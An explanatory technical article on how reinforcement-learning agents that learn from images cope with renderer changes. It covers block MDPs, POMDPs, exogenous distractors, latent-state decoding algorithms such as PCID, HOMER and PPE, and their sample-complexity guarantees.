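# Testing visual generalisation in reinforcement learning with block MDPs and partially observable settings

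## What an agent can see in MDPs, POMDPs and block MDPs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Suppose a robot has learned from camera images to carry cups from a sink to a shelf, and then somebody repaints the kitchen. The cups weigh the same, the shelf is in the same place and the same deliveries earn the same reward, but every camera image is different. Agents that learn from images often fail after a change like this. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) found that new backgrounds or lighting could ruin an agent's success in a simple platform game, even though the rules had not changed.

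To study such failures, researchers separate the latent state from the renderer. The latent state is the hidden description of the situation that determines what happens next and what earns reward. The renderer, also called an emission function or observation kernel, is the rule (possibly random) that turns a latent state into an observation, which is whatever the agent receives at one step. Repainting the kitchen changes the renderer but not the latent states. How much trouble this causes depends on what the agent can work out about the latent state from an image, and the field has several formal settings that differ on this point.

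### Seeing the state and seeing a picture of it

The simplest setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state itself. An MDP is a tuple (Z, A, p, R, ρ, γ), where Z is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function p(z′ | z, a) gives the probability that action a in state z leads to state z′, R(z, a) is the reward, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

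A policy π(a | z) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return over one episode, meaning one run of the task, is the discounted sum of rewards

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + …

and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls the property that makes MDPs convenient: some optimal policy needs only the current state, so the agent can forget the past without loss.

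A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations X and a renderer q to the MDP, giving the tuple (Z, A, X, p, q, R, ρ, γ). At each step the environment draws an observation x from q(x | z), and the agent sees x but never z. Two latent states may produce the same x, in which case the agent can't tell them apart from x alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore writes a POMDP policy as a rule over all past observations and actions. An agent can also keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over latent states, and update it as observations arrive. A policy π(a | x) that uses only the current observation is called a reactive policy. In a POMDP, even the best reactive policy may achieve a lower return than an agent with memory could.

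Because POMDPs are so general, they can be hard to solve. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that computing an optimal policy is intractable in general, and that learning an unknown POMDP can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. These are worst cases, though, and a POMDP doesn't necessarily hide anything important from the agent. An MDP is a POMDP whose renderer outputs the state itself, so how much is hidden depends on the particular q.

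### Images that are large but complete

A camera image can contain millions of numbers, most of them noise, and still settle every question about the latent state. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, gave this case the name block MDP. Its tuple is that of a POMDP, (Z, A, X, p, q, R, ρ, γ), with one condition on the renderer, the block assumption:

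if z₁ ≠ z₂, then supp q(· | z₁) ∩ supp q(· | z₂) = ∅.

Here supp, the support, is the set of observations that the renderer can produce from a given latent state. One latent state may have any number of renderings, but no rendering may come from two latent states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each latent state, and hence the name. The agent sees an image from which the latent state could in principle be read off. (Du and colleagues studied exploration and mostly left rewards out. The tuple with R and γ follows the later usage of Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*.)

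The block assumption guarantees that a perfect decoder f exists, a function with f(x) = z for every image x that z can produce. From this it follows in a few steps that the images themselves behave like the states of an MDP. Suppose the agent receives x and takes action a. The latent state must be f(x), so the next latent state is z′ with probability p(z′ | f(x), a), and the renderer then draws x′ from q(x′ | z′). Normally one would have to add up over every z′ that might have produced x′. Only one can have done so, namely f(x′), and the sum shrinks to a single term:

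P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | f(x′)) · p(f(x′) | f(x), a).

The right-hand side does not depend on anything earlier than x. The reward, R(f(x), a), also depends only on the current image and action. So a block MDP is an MDP over observations, and a reactive policy can be optimal in it. The agent is not given the decoder f, and algorithms that learn one from experience are a separate research topic.

Conversely, any MDP can be written as a block MDP by letting the renderer show each state as it is. Different states then have different renderings, so the block assumption holds trivially. This is why Luo and colleagues can call the two classes equivalent. The original definition allows only finitely many latent states, so under that definition the argument works only for finite MDPs. The block MDP describes no new kind of task, but it is useful because it separates a possibly tiny set of latent states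 from an enormous set of images. Du and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned the decoder perfectly is left with a problem small enough for a table, where exploration is tractable.

The assumption is still demanding. A pillar that hides a cup violates it, because the image is the same whether or not the cup is there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks severe, but defend it by citing earlier results showing that efficient learning is impossible without it if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the latent state. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) give a more intuitive defence in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. If the same image can come from latent states with different values, that image has no single correct value, and the agent faces a POMDP.

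### Ducks, levels and wallpaper

Many images contain things that move by themselves and have nothing to do with the task. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, imagine an agent walking through a park beside a pond. Its position on the path responds to its actions. The ducks, the swaying trees and the changing light do not. Their exogenous block MDP splits the latent state into z = (s, ξ), where s is the part that actions affect and ξ, the exogenous part, goes its own way:

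p(z′ | z, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · u(ξ′ | ξ).

The starting distribution factors in the same way. The full tuple is (S × Ξ, A, X, p, u, q, R, ρ, γ), where S and Ξ are the sets of possible values of s and ξ. The agent sees a single image that mixes the path and the ducks. Strictly, the 2021 definition restricts only the dynamics and lets the reward depend on the whole observation. Luo and colleagues add that the reward is R(s, a), so the ducks cannot affect it. Experiments with distractors, which are visible things that affect neither the dynamics nor the reward, need this stronger version.

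An ordinary block MDP can include the ducks if every arrangement of ducks counts as part of the latent state. Ten positions on the path and a thousand arrangements of ducks would then make ten thousand latent states, though the task needs only ten. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes noise that the renderer draws afresh at every step, which plain block MDPs allow, from exogenous noise with its own dynamics. The ducks are the second kind, because a duck on the left of the picture now will probably still be there in the next frame. An agent that learns by predicting images may use a lot of its capacity to predict ducks. In the driving example in *DMC-VB* (2024), a collection of control tasks with visual distractors, the other vehicles and obstacles belong to s and the background scenery belongs to ξ.

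Read literally, the block assumption requires that the agent could recover ξ as well as s from the image. Tests do not always meet this requirement. When Luo and colleagues play a video behind a simulated robot, ξ is the number of the current frame, so if two frames are identical, the agent cannot tell from the image which one it is seeing. This is harmless for control because the agent can still recover s, and ξ affects neither s nor the reward.

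Backgrounds and game levels often change only between episodes. The contextual MDP covers this case. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it, up to notation, as a tuple (Z, A, X, R, p, C, q, ρ(z | c), κ(c)). C is the set of contexts. The environment draws a context c from κ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The context can influence everything except the set of available actions. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, the context is the number that seeds a level. In the Distracting Control Suite, it is a list of settings such as object colours and camera angle.

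What the agent sees in a contextual MDP depends on q. If each observation shows both the context and the underlying state, the family is a single MDP whose state includes the context. If the context is hidden, the agent faces a POMDP and has to infer the context and track its uncertainty about it, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) describes. Even when the context is shown, the problem may still be partially observable, because q may hide part of the underlying state. A static background can be described either as an exogenous part ξ that stays constant or as a context that affects only the renderer.

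### A door in two colours

Two renderers that are harmless separately can make a problem hard together, as in the following example. A door is open or closed with equal probability, and the environment resamples its state at every step, regardless of what the agent does. The agent can walk or pull the handle. It gets a reward of 1 for walking when the door is open or pulling when it is closed, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last only ten steps, so rewards are not discounted.

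Renderer A paints open doors red and closed doors blue. It can use any shade of either colour, since the block assumption permits many renderings of one latent state, and no shade is used for both open and closed doors. The decoder maps red to open and blue to closed. The reactive policy "walk at red, pull at blue" earns 10, the maximum. Renderer B paints open doors blue and closed doors red. This also gives a block MDP, but with the opposite decoder, and the policy "walk at blue, pull at red" earns 10.

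Now let the environment pick A or B by a fair coin at the start of each episode and not tell the agent which. The agent sees a red door. Either the renderer is A and the door is open, or the renderer is B and the door is closed, and both cases have probability one quarter, so the chance that the door is open is

P(open | red) = ¼ ÷ (¼ + ¼) = ½.

The same is true of a blue image. The colour now carries no information about the door, so every reactive policy, including a random one, has an expected reward of one half per step, or 5 over the episode. The combined task is a POMDP because its latent state consists of the door and the renderer, and a red image is compatible with two latent states that require different actions.

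An agent that remembers its rewards does much better. It has to guess at the first step, but the reward tells it which renderer it faces. If it walks at a red door, a reward of 1 means that the door was open and the renderer is A, while a reward of 0 means that the renderer is B. It then makes no mistakes in the remaining nine steps, so its expected return is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, nearly double what any reactive policy can achieve.

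Zhang and colleagues rule the difficulty out with a condition across renderers. They consider a family of environments that share latent states and transitions and differ in their renderers. For any two renderers q₁ and q₂ in the family, they require:

if range q₁(·, z) ∩ range q₂(·, z′) ≠ ∅, then z = z′.

The range is the set of images that a renderer can produce from one latent state as its random noise varies. An image may appear under several renderers, but it must correspond to the same latent state under all of them. A and B violate this condition because red means open under one and closed under the other. A small lamp in the corner of the picture, lit only under A, would fix this, because red with the lamp lit and red with it unlit would be different images, each with one meaning. Zhang and colleagues use "block MDP" for the whole family of environments with its cross-renderer condition,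 whereas Du and colleagues use it for one environment with one renderer.

The condition guarantees that a single decoder exists for the whole family, but an agent may not be able to learn it from a few of the renderers. Suppose that renderer C paints open doors orange and closed doors green. A and C satisfy the condition because they share no images, yet an agent trained on A has never seen orange or green and cannot tell which means open. This uncertainty comes from limited training, which is a different problem from an image having two meanings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that renderers with no images in common can make the problem arbitrarily difficult, and they focus on families whose images overlap in some structured way.

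### Memory, and why one frame hides velocity

Far more often, an image is incomplete because it doesn't show motion. Efroni, Jin and colleagues give the example of a robot with a camera on its front. One image may show where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, which it needs to know to decide how hard to brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with Pong and Breakout, two early video games. A ball in the middle of the screen looks the same whether it is travelling left or right, but the best move for the paddle depends on the direction. Two frames are enough to tell. If the ball is at pixel 80 in one frame and pixel 84 in the next, it is moving right at about 4 pixels per frame.

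The usual remedy is frame stacking, which gives the agent the last few images together as one input. Efroni and colleagues formalise this with m-step decodable POMDPs, in which the last m observations and the actions taken between them determine the latent state. A block MDP is the case m = 1, where the agent needs no memory. For larger m, one can treat the window of observations and actions as a single "megastate". Efroni and colleagues prove that the megastates form an MDP, and that an optimal policy for this MDP is optimal for the original task.

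Efroni and colleagues show that for some tasks of this kind, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions and m is the length of the window. With the Atari console's 18 joystick actions and a window of four, Aᵐ is already above 100,000. Atari games are much easier than these worst-case tasks, and a handful of frames has worked well in practice.

In practice, preprocessing determines what counts as "the observation". By default, Atari software repeats each chosen action for four frames, merges the last two by taking the brighter value at each pixel, and stacks four of the merged images. Castro found that changing the amount of stacking or skipping had a large effect on the scores of DQN, a well-known game-playing agent, and therefore argues that single Atari screens are the observations of a POMDP. In simulated robotics, *Mastering Visual Continuous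 Control* (2021) stacks three images and calls the stack a state. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) say that they do not address partial observability and treat stacked frames as the full state, as an approximation.

The approximation can fail because an ordinary frame stack contains only images, whereas the windows in the theorem of Efroni and colleagues also contain actions, and because anything that left the picture before the oldest frame in the stack is still hidden. The two-colour door is an extreme case. Under both A and B, the colours form a random sequence of reds and blues with even odds, so a stack of a thousand frames would give the agent no more information about the renderer than a single frame. The agent would need its past rewards to identify the renderer. For problems that require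 longer memory, an agent can learn a memory function, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes as a map that condenses past observations and actions into a short list of numbers.

Whether an agent is reactive also depends on what one counts as its observation. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that one can rewrite any finite-memory policy as a memoryless policy over a larger state. For example, an agent that reads four stacked frames and remembers nothing else is reactive if the whole stack is the observation, but has a four-frame memory if each camera frame is a separate observation.

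Most agents in this field use an encoder to turn the observation into a compact internal representation. For images, the encoder is usually a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small learned filters across the picture and so responds to a pattern wherever it appears. Two common learning algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change it. SAC trains a critic to estimate the long-run value of actions, and an actor to balance choosing high-value actions against keeping its choices random.

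### Changing the renderer between training and test

A visual shift is a change of renderer between training and test that leaves latent states, dynamics and rewards unchanged. Cherepanov and colleagues write it as a family of POMDPs in which only the renderer varies with the visual settings. If the policy is reactive, new settings can affect its performance only by changing its probability of taking each action in each latent state. They call these probabilities the induced state policy. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot manipulation, describes the same kind of change using a pair of MDPs over stacked frames rather than POMDPs. The two MDPs have the same transitions and rewards but differ in colour and brightness.

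The standard measure of damage is the generalisation gap,

gap(π) = (expected return in training conditions) − (expected return in test conditions).

In the doors example, the policy "walk at red, pull at blue" earns 10 under A and 0 under B, a gap of 10. A policy that ignores the picture and flips a coin earns 5 under both, so its gap is 0 even though it does worse under A. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap can mislead in this way. They recommend performance in the test conditions as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement for comparing agents that score about the same. Cherepanov and colleagues add that return combines several things, such as penalties and rewards for partial progress, so the gap can be modest even when an agent no longer finishes the task. They report distance travelled and task success alongside return.

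The definition of a visual shift does not require the cross-renderer condition to hold. Going from A to B changes only the renderer, so it counts as a visual shift, even though no agent trained only on A could be expected to succeed on B at its first attempt. A large gap is therefore evidence against the agent only if what it could have learned in training is enough to find the right answer from the new images. This is usually clear for a repainted kitchen, but it is worth checking for heavy colour filters or darkness.

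Tests also differ in how far their conditions are from those in training. Kirk and colleagues classify problems by whether the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. They do in Procgen's usual protocol, where the agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on levels drawn from the full range that produced those 200. Training in a simulator and testing on a physical robot changes the distribution. Luo and colleagues' in-distribution tests use an environment identical to the training one, including its distractions, while their out-of-distribution tests keep the task but use different distractions, such as videos from a separate test set. An agent tested on unseen videos of a familiar type could therefore be out of distribution for Luo and colleagues but in distribution for Kirk and colleagues, so it is safer to check exactly what was new at test time than to rely on either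 label.

### Bisimulation

If a good encoder should treat the old kitchen and the repainted one alike, one needs a rule for which differences it may ignore. Bisimulation supplies one. It is a grouping of states in which all members of a group earn the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Formally, whenever z₁ and z₂ belong to one group, the following must hold for every action a and every group G:

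R(z₁, a) = R(z₂, a) and P(G | z₁, a) = P(G | z₂, a),

where P(G | z, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in G. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper changes neither the rewards nor what follows from any action, so a bisimulation can group kitchens by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the walls.

The definition is recursive. It groups states partly by the groups that come next, so it takes later rewards into account. Two states with equal immediate rewards fall into different groups if they lead to different rewards a hundred steps later. In a block MDP, all renderings of one latent state are bisimilar. Bisimulation can also merge distinct latent states if their rewards and futures are the same. Efroni and colleagues, who discuss the park with the ducks, point out that if every reward is the same, all states merge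 into one, so bisimulation doesn't help an agent explore before it has found its first reward.

The relation is also too strict for tasks with continuous quantities such as joint angles, where the slightest difference in reward puts two states into separate groups and the grouping becomes nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on stacked frames and invariant representations, therefore use a distance instead of the yes-or-no relation. The distance is zero for bisimilar states and grows with the difference between two states' immediate rewards and between the states likely to follow them.

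## Learning to decode the hidden state

The block assumption guarantees that a perfect decoder exists, but the agent has to find it without ever seeing a latent state. It also has to collect its own training data. A decoder needs images from every latent state, and an agent that can't yet decode images can't reliably steer towards the states it has missed. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) describe decoding and exploration as interlocking problems in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. Du and colleagues introduced the block MDP to show that an agent can solve both together in a broad class of tasks, using an amount of experience that depends on the number of latent states, not the number of possible images.

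### Predicting where an observation came from

The aim is to learn a policy cover, a set of policies that includes, for each latent state, one that reaches it with nearly the highest probability possible. This stage does not use rewards. An agent that can reach every latent state can try each action there, measure any reward specified later, and plan accordingly.

The algorithm of Du and colleagues, Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding (PCID), works forward through the episode one time step at a time. Once it has a decoder and a cover for step h − 1, the agent picks a policy from that cover at random, follows it, takes one random action and receives a new image x′. It records x′ with the decoded previous state and the action. After many such episodes, PCID uses least squares to fit a function that predicts the previous state and action from x′ alone.

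The target of this regression is a row of zeros with a single 1 for the pair that actually occurred, so the best prediction is a row of probabilities. If z′ is the latent state behind x′, the entry for state z and action a is

b(z, a | z′) = p(z′ | z, a) ν(z, a) ÷ Σ p(z′ | z̃, ã) ν(z̃, ã),

where ν(z, a) is the frequency of the pair in the data and the sum runs over all pairs. The image matters only through z′, because the renderer draws the pixels without regard to how the agent arrived. All images of one latent state therefore share the same ideal prediction, however different they look.

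For example, suppose step h − 1 has a single latent state, a corridor, where the agent turns left or right equally often. Turning left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the study with probability 0.1, and turning right does the reverse. The ideal prediction is (0.9 left, 0.1 right) for any image of the kitchen and (0.1 left, 0.9 right) for any image of the study. PCID clusters images whose predictions are close together and treats each cluster as a discovered latent state. It decodes a later image by finding the nearest cluster. It then uses the decoded data to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one cluster to another, and plans a policy for reaching each new cluster. These policies form the cover for step h, and the procedure moves on to the next step.

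The clustering works only if different latent states have different histories. Du and colleagues call a task γ-separable if, for any two latent states at the same step, the absolute differences between the entries of their predictions sum to at least γ. In the corridor example the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If each turn led to either room with equal probability, both predictions would be (0.5, 0.5) and PCID would merge the rooms. When transitions are deterministic, γ always takes its maximum value of 2, because each state-action pair leads to only one state. The proof also assumes finitely many latent states, a fixed starting state, and a set G of candidate prediction functions that includes the correct one.

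Under these assumptions, if transitions are deterministic, PCID finds an exact cover with high probability after roughly

M² K² H log|G|

episodes, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. M is the largest number of latent states at any step, K is the number of actions and H is the length of an episode. The number of possible images doesn't appear. The size of G does, but only through its logarithm, so even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates contribute a factor of only about 700. Results of this kind are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. As Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines the term, the learned policy must come within a chosen error ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a stated number of episodes.

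Random transitions make the bound much larger. The regression at each step then needs on the order of M⁴K⁴H log|G| ÷ (εμ³γ²) episodes, where μ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach latent state. The theorem also requires ε to be below about μ³γ ÷ (M⁴K³H), and substituting this value gives M⁸K⁷H² log|G| ÷ (μ⁶γ³). With three latent states per step and four actions, M²K² is 144, but M⁸K⁷ is about 107 million. So the theorem establishes polynomial growth, but it can't be used to estimate how long training takes in practice.

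### The combination lock

Du and colleagues tested PCID on a task they liken to a combination lock. Each of its H steps has two good latent states, a dead end and four actions. From a good state, two actions lead to good states at the next step and two lead to the dead end, which the agent cannot leave. The correct actions differ from state to state and are set at random when the environment is created. The agent can earn a reward only at the last step, where two of the four actions in a good state give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Only 2ᴴ of the 4ᴴ action sequences can earn a reward, so random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ, or about one in a million for 20 steps.

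The agent sees a string of H + 3 bits. Three bits mark the latent state, and the renderer draws the other H uniformly at random at every step. In a second version, Gaussian noise corrupts the state markers, which breaks the block assumption because two latent states can produce the same observation. Each version has a variant with deterministic transitions and one with random transitions, where a winning action leads to the other good state with probability 0.1. A lock counted as solved when the average reward reached 0.25, half the optimum, within 100,000 episodes. Du and colleagues ran each setting 25 times and reported medians.

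For comparison, they gave two other algorithms direct access to the latent states. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and explores by occasionally taking random actions, couldn't solve locks of 15 steps or more. Optimistic Q-learning, which explores systematically, solved them quickly. PCID received only the bit strings and needed about five times as many episodes as optimistic Q-learning. That number grew almost in proportion to H, far more slowly than the theorem's bound. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 on the state markers, PCID with linear prediction functions failed on the 40-step lock with random transitions, and with small neural networks it already failed at 30 steps.

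This is strong evidence about exploration but weak evidence about vision, because a linear function can decode the state from three of the bits and the renderer stayed the same throughout.

Misra and colleagues removed the separability condition with an algorithm called HOMER. It mixes real transitions (x, a, x′) with imposters, in which x′ comes from some other transition, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The classifier must compress each image into one of a limited number of codes. In the corridor where either turn leads to the kitchen or the study with equal probability, the two rooms can share a code because neither provides any information about the previous action. This merger does not harm exploration. Misra and colleagues prove that when two images have the same backward probabilities, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching one also maximises the probability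 of reaching the other, so a single policy can serve both. On a task where random search finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy and outperformed PCID.

### Backgrounds that move by themselves

HOMER's theorem holds for block MDPs in general, but its bound grows with the number of latent states HOMER has to distinguish. Suppose the ducks in the previous section's pond sit still during each episode but are arranged differently from one episode to the next. They are then in the same place in both images of a real transition, but usually not in an imposter. Encoding the ducks helps the classifier, so HOMER ends up with a separate code for every combination of path position and duck arrangement. Efroni and colleagues prove that this can happen in exogenous block MDPs.

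Predicting actions avoids the problem. Let x be the image before action a, and let x′ be the image k steps later. Behind them are the controllable parts s and s′ and the exogenous parts ξ and ξ′. If the agent chooses its actions without regard to ξ, the probability of the later image splits into three factors:

P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | s′, ξ′) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ),

where the last two probabilities refer to what happens over k steps. To find the probability of the first action given both images, one applies Bayes' rule. This means multiplying by π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a, and dividing by the same product summed over all actions b. The rendering factor and the duck factor do not involve the action, so they appear in every term and cancel:

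P(a | x, x′) = π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) ÷ Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, b).

The ducks would have drifted from ξ to ξ′ whatever the agent did, so their movement is no evidence about its action. This argument requires the condition on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stopped whenever a duck stood in its way, a duck on the path would mean the agent had probably stopped, and the best predictor would have to use information about the ducks. Random actions always satisfy the condition.

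The calculation shows that an encoder can ignore the background but doesn't guarantee that it will, because an encoder that copied the entire image would predict the action just as well. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) therefore look for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that predict best. Their method, AC-State, approximates this in practice with a bottleneck that limits how much information gets through.

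### Why one step is not enough

The cancellation also works for k = 1, so predicting the action between two consecutive images filters out the ducks too. But it can filter out too much. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall, where left leads to the kitchen and right to the study. From the kitchen, left leads to the pantry and right to the porch. From the study, left leads to a closet and right to a balcony. The episode ends after the second move.

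An encoder trained to predict the action taken in a single step can give the pantry and the closet the same code. The robot goes left to get from the kitchen to the pantry and also from the study to the closet, so no single-step prediction requires the encoder to tell the two rooms apart. If the only reward is in the pantry, the agent can't recognise the rewarded room. Predicting the first action of a two-step path separates the rooms, because a robot starting in the hall must go left first to reach the pantry and right first to reach the closet.

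Efroni and colleagues built the multi-step idea into an exploration algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). A path is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out without looking, so the background can't influence it. At each step, PPE extends every surviving path by every possible action, runs the extended paths at random and trains a classifier to predict from the final image which path produced it. When two paths lead to the same controllable state, the classifier gives them the same probability on every image, and PPE discards one. For nearly deterministic dynamics, the number of episodes grows as

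|S|² K² H log(|F| |S| K H ÷ δ),

where |S| is the number of controllable states and F is the set of candidate classifiers. Neither the number of images nor the number of duck arrangements appears. "Nearly deterministic" is a strict requirement, since the allowed deviation is at most 1 ÷ (4|S|H), or one part in 20,000 for 100 states and 50 steps.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a harder combination lock with ten actions and a small reward that can draw agents away from the large one. Its observations mix the state with a background of H bits, each flipping with probability 0.1 per step. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an added exploration bonus solved only the 5- and 10-step locks, and plain PPO, HOMER, one-step action prediction and a bisimulation method solved none within 500,000 episodes. A separate test of the decoders on a two-step lock helps explain the failures.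 HOMER decoded the state well without a moving background, but its accuracy fell sharply with a 100-bit one. One-step prediction failed even without a background because it did not distinguish the two good states at the end of the lock.

Lamb and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with a physical robot arm that moved between nine positions on a grid with some walls. The scene also contained a television playing a video, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp and four drinking-bird toys. They recorded six hours of random movements, about 14,000 samples, and measured how well each method's learned code predicted the arm's true position. Accuracy was 99.83% for AC-State and 86.75% for one-step prediction, which had merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the image, reached only 20.82%.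 The comparison covers methods that learn without rewards, on a task with only nine states. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a finite number of states excludes continuous control and becomes impractical for an arm with many joints or a robot handling several objects.

Their proof also had flaws. It required the gap k to go up to the diameter D, the largest number of steps needed to get from any controllable state to any other. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) give a four-state counterexample with D = 3 where two states become distinguishable only at k = 4. They prove that a maximum gap of 2D² + D (210 steps for D = 10) is enough whenever two states can be reached from a common state in the same number of steps, and that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

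Some states never meet that condition. Suppose that after the robot's second move, any action takes it back to the hall, where the cycle starts again. It can then be in the hall only at every third step, and in the kitchen or study only at the step after. No starting point leads to both the hall and the kitchen in the same number of steps, so an encoder can give them the same code without losing accuracy, however large k is. Levine and colleagues fix this by also training the encoder so that the current code and action predict the next code. If the hall and the kitchen share a code, going left from it leads sometimes to the kitchen and sometimes to the pantry, which raises the prediction error. They prove that with this addition and unlimited data, any encoder with the lowest possible loss is correct.

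Agents for realistic control tasks seldom meet the conditions of these proofs. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which trains a model by single-step action prediction, lists how its setting differs: states and actions are continuous, transitions may be random, and no bottleneck limits the number of codes.

### Videos without action labels

Most videos don't include the actions taken, which makes moving backgrounds much harder to filter out. A video of five people walking through a station, for example, doesn't show which of them the agent is supposed to control. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 paper that separated fresh noise from exogenous noise, proves that efficient learning from videos without recorded actions is possible in block MDPs but not, in general, in exogenous block MDPs.

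Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, get around this result by using videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Suppose that agent 1 turns left 80% of the time and agent 2 only 30%, and that a classifier is given a frame from after the turn and has to guess which agent it shows. With equally many videos of each, a frame on the left shows agent 1 with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), about 73%, and a frame on the right does so with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), about 22%. The passers-by don't help because they behave the same in both sets of videos. The best classifier therefore guesses "agent 1" on the left and "agent 2" on the right, which makes it a decoder for left and right.

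The full algorithm, CRAFT, handles more states and longer episodes by grouping pairs of consecutive frames according to how likely each agent was to produce them. Its sample bound doesn't depend on the number of background states. CRAFT needs deterministic controllable dynamics, good coverage by both agents, and policies that ignore the background and differ noticeably at every state where there is a choice. The background must also follow the same rules in both sets of videos. If one agent walked in summer and the other in winter, the classifier could identify the agent from the snow and ignore the path. The experiments so far cover only a toy problem.

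Theorists have since applied the exogenous block MDP to other problems. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses it to analyse methods that infer the actions missing from video. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. An expert might choose between equally good routes by looking at the ducks. Copying its choices would then require modelling the ducks, even though they don't affect the value of any route. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner needs only to represent the expert's values if it can question the expert in the situations it reaches itself, but that a learner that has only recordings can't in general rely on this.

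In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) study MDPs in which actions cannot influence part of the state. They bound regret, the reward lost during learning compared with an optimal policy. The leading terms of their bound grow with the number of exogenous states, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable. This doesn't contradict PPE's bound, because the exogenous state in their setting can affect which action is best. A trader, for example, can't control a market price but has to know it. PPE can avoid learning about the ducks because they affect neither the path nor the reward.

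### The same decoder under a new renderer

PAC guarantees involve a kind of visual generalisation. With enough noise, an agent in a block MDP may never see the same image twice, so its decoder must work on images that were not in the training data. For PCID with random transitions, Du and colleagues prove that the decoder has small error on new images x drawn from q(x | z), for every latent state z. But q is the renderer that produced the training data, so the guarantee does not cover a visual shift, which replaces q.

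In the painted doors example from the previous section, training on red and blue doors left the meaning of orange and green open. Suppose that G contains two decoders that agree on red and blue but assign opposite meanings to orange and green. The theorem holds equally for both, yet under the orange and green renderer one is always right and the other always wrong. The background results are limited in the same way. Lamb and colleagues' formula for the best action predictor applies only to pairs of images that can occur under the training conditions, so an encoder that ignores every duck in the training data may still respond to a swan.

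Even a new renderer that produces only familiar images can be a problem. Let C be the largest value of q̃(x | z) ÷ q(x | z), where q̃ is the new renderer. Summing over the images that the decoder gets wrong gives

error under q̃ ≤ C × error under q.

Suppose a 20-step lock has 20 coin-flip bits and the test renderer sets them all to 1. Training could produce this pattern too, but only with probability 2⁻²⁰, so C is about a million. A decoder with a 1% error in training could be wrong on this pattern every time. If the test renderer can produce images that the training renderer couldn't, C is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

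The range of training backgrounds matters for the same reason. If an agent trains in front of ten looped videos, the guarantee covers only those ten videos, however many episodes it trains for. In a visual grid world, Efroni and colleagues drew moving ellipses over the picture, with new positions, sizes and colours in every episode. PPE therefore had to handle arrangements it had never seen, although they all came from one random process.

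One part of PPE's result, its set of paths, still works after a change of renderer. The paths are fixed action sequences, and a visual shift doesn't change the latent dynamics, so each path still leads to the same state. The agent could rerun the paths under the new renderer and train a new decoder on the resulting images. However, that would be further training under the test conditions, so a policy that has to work at the first attempt can't rely on it.

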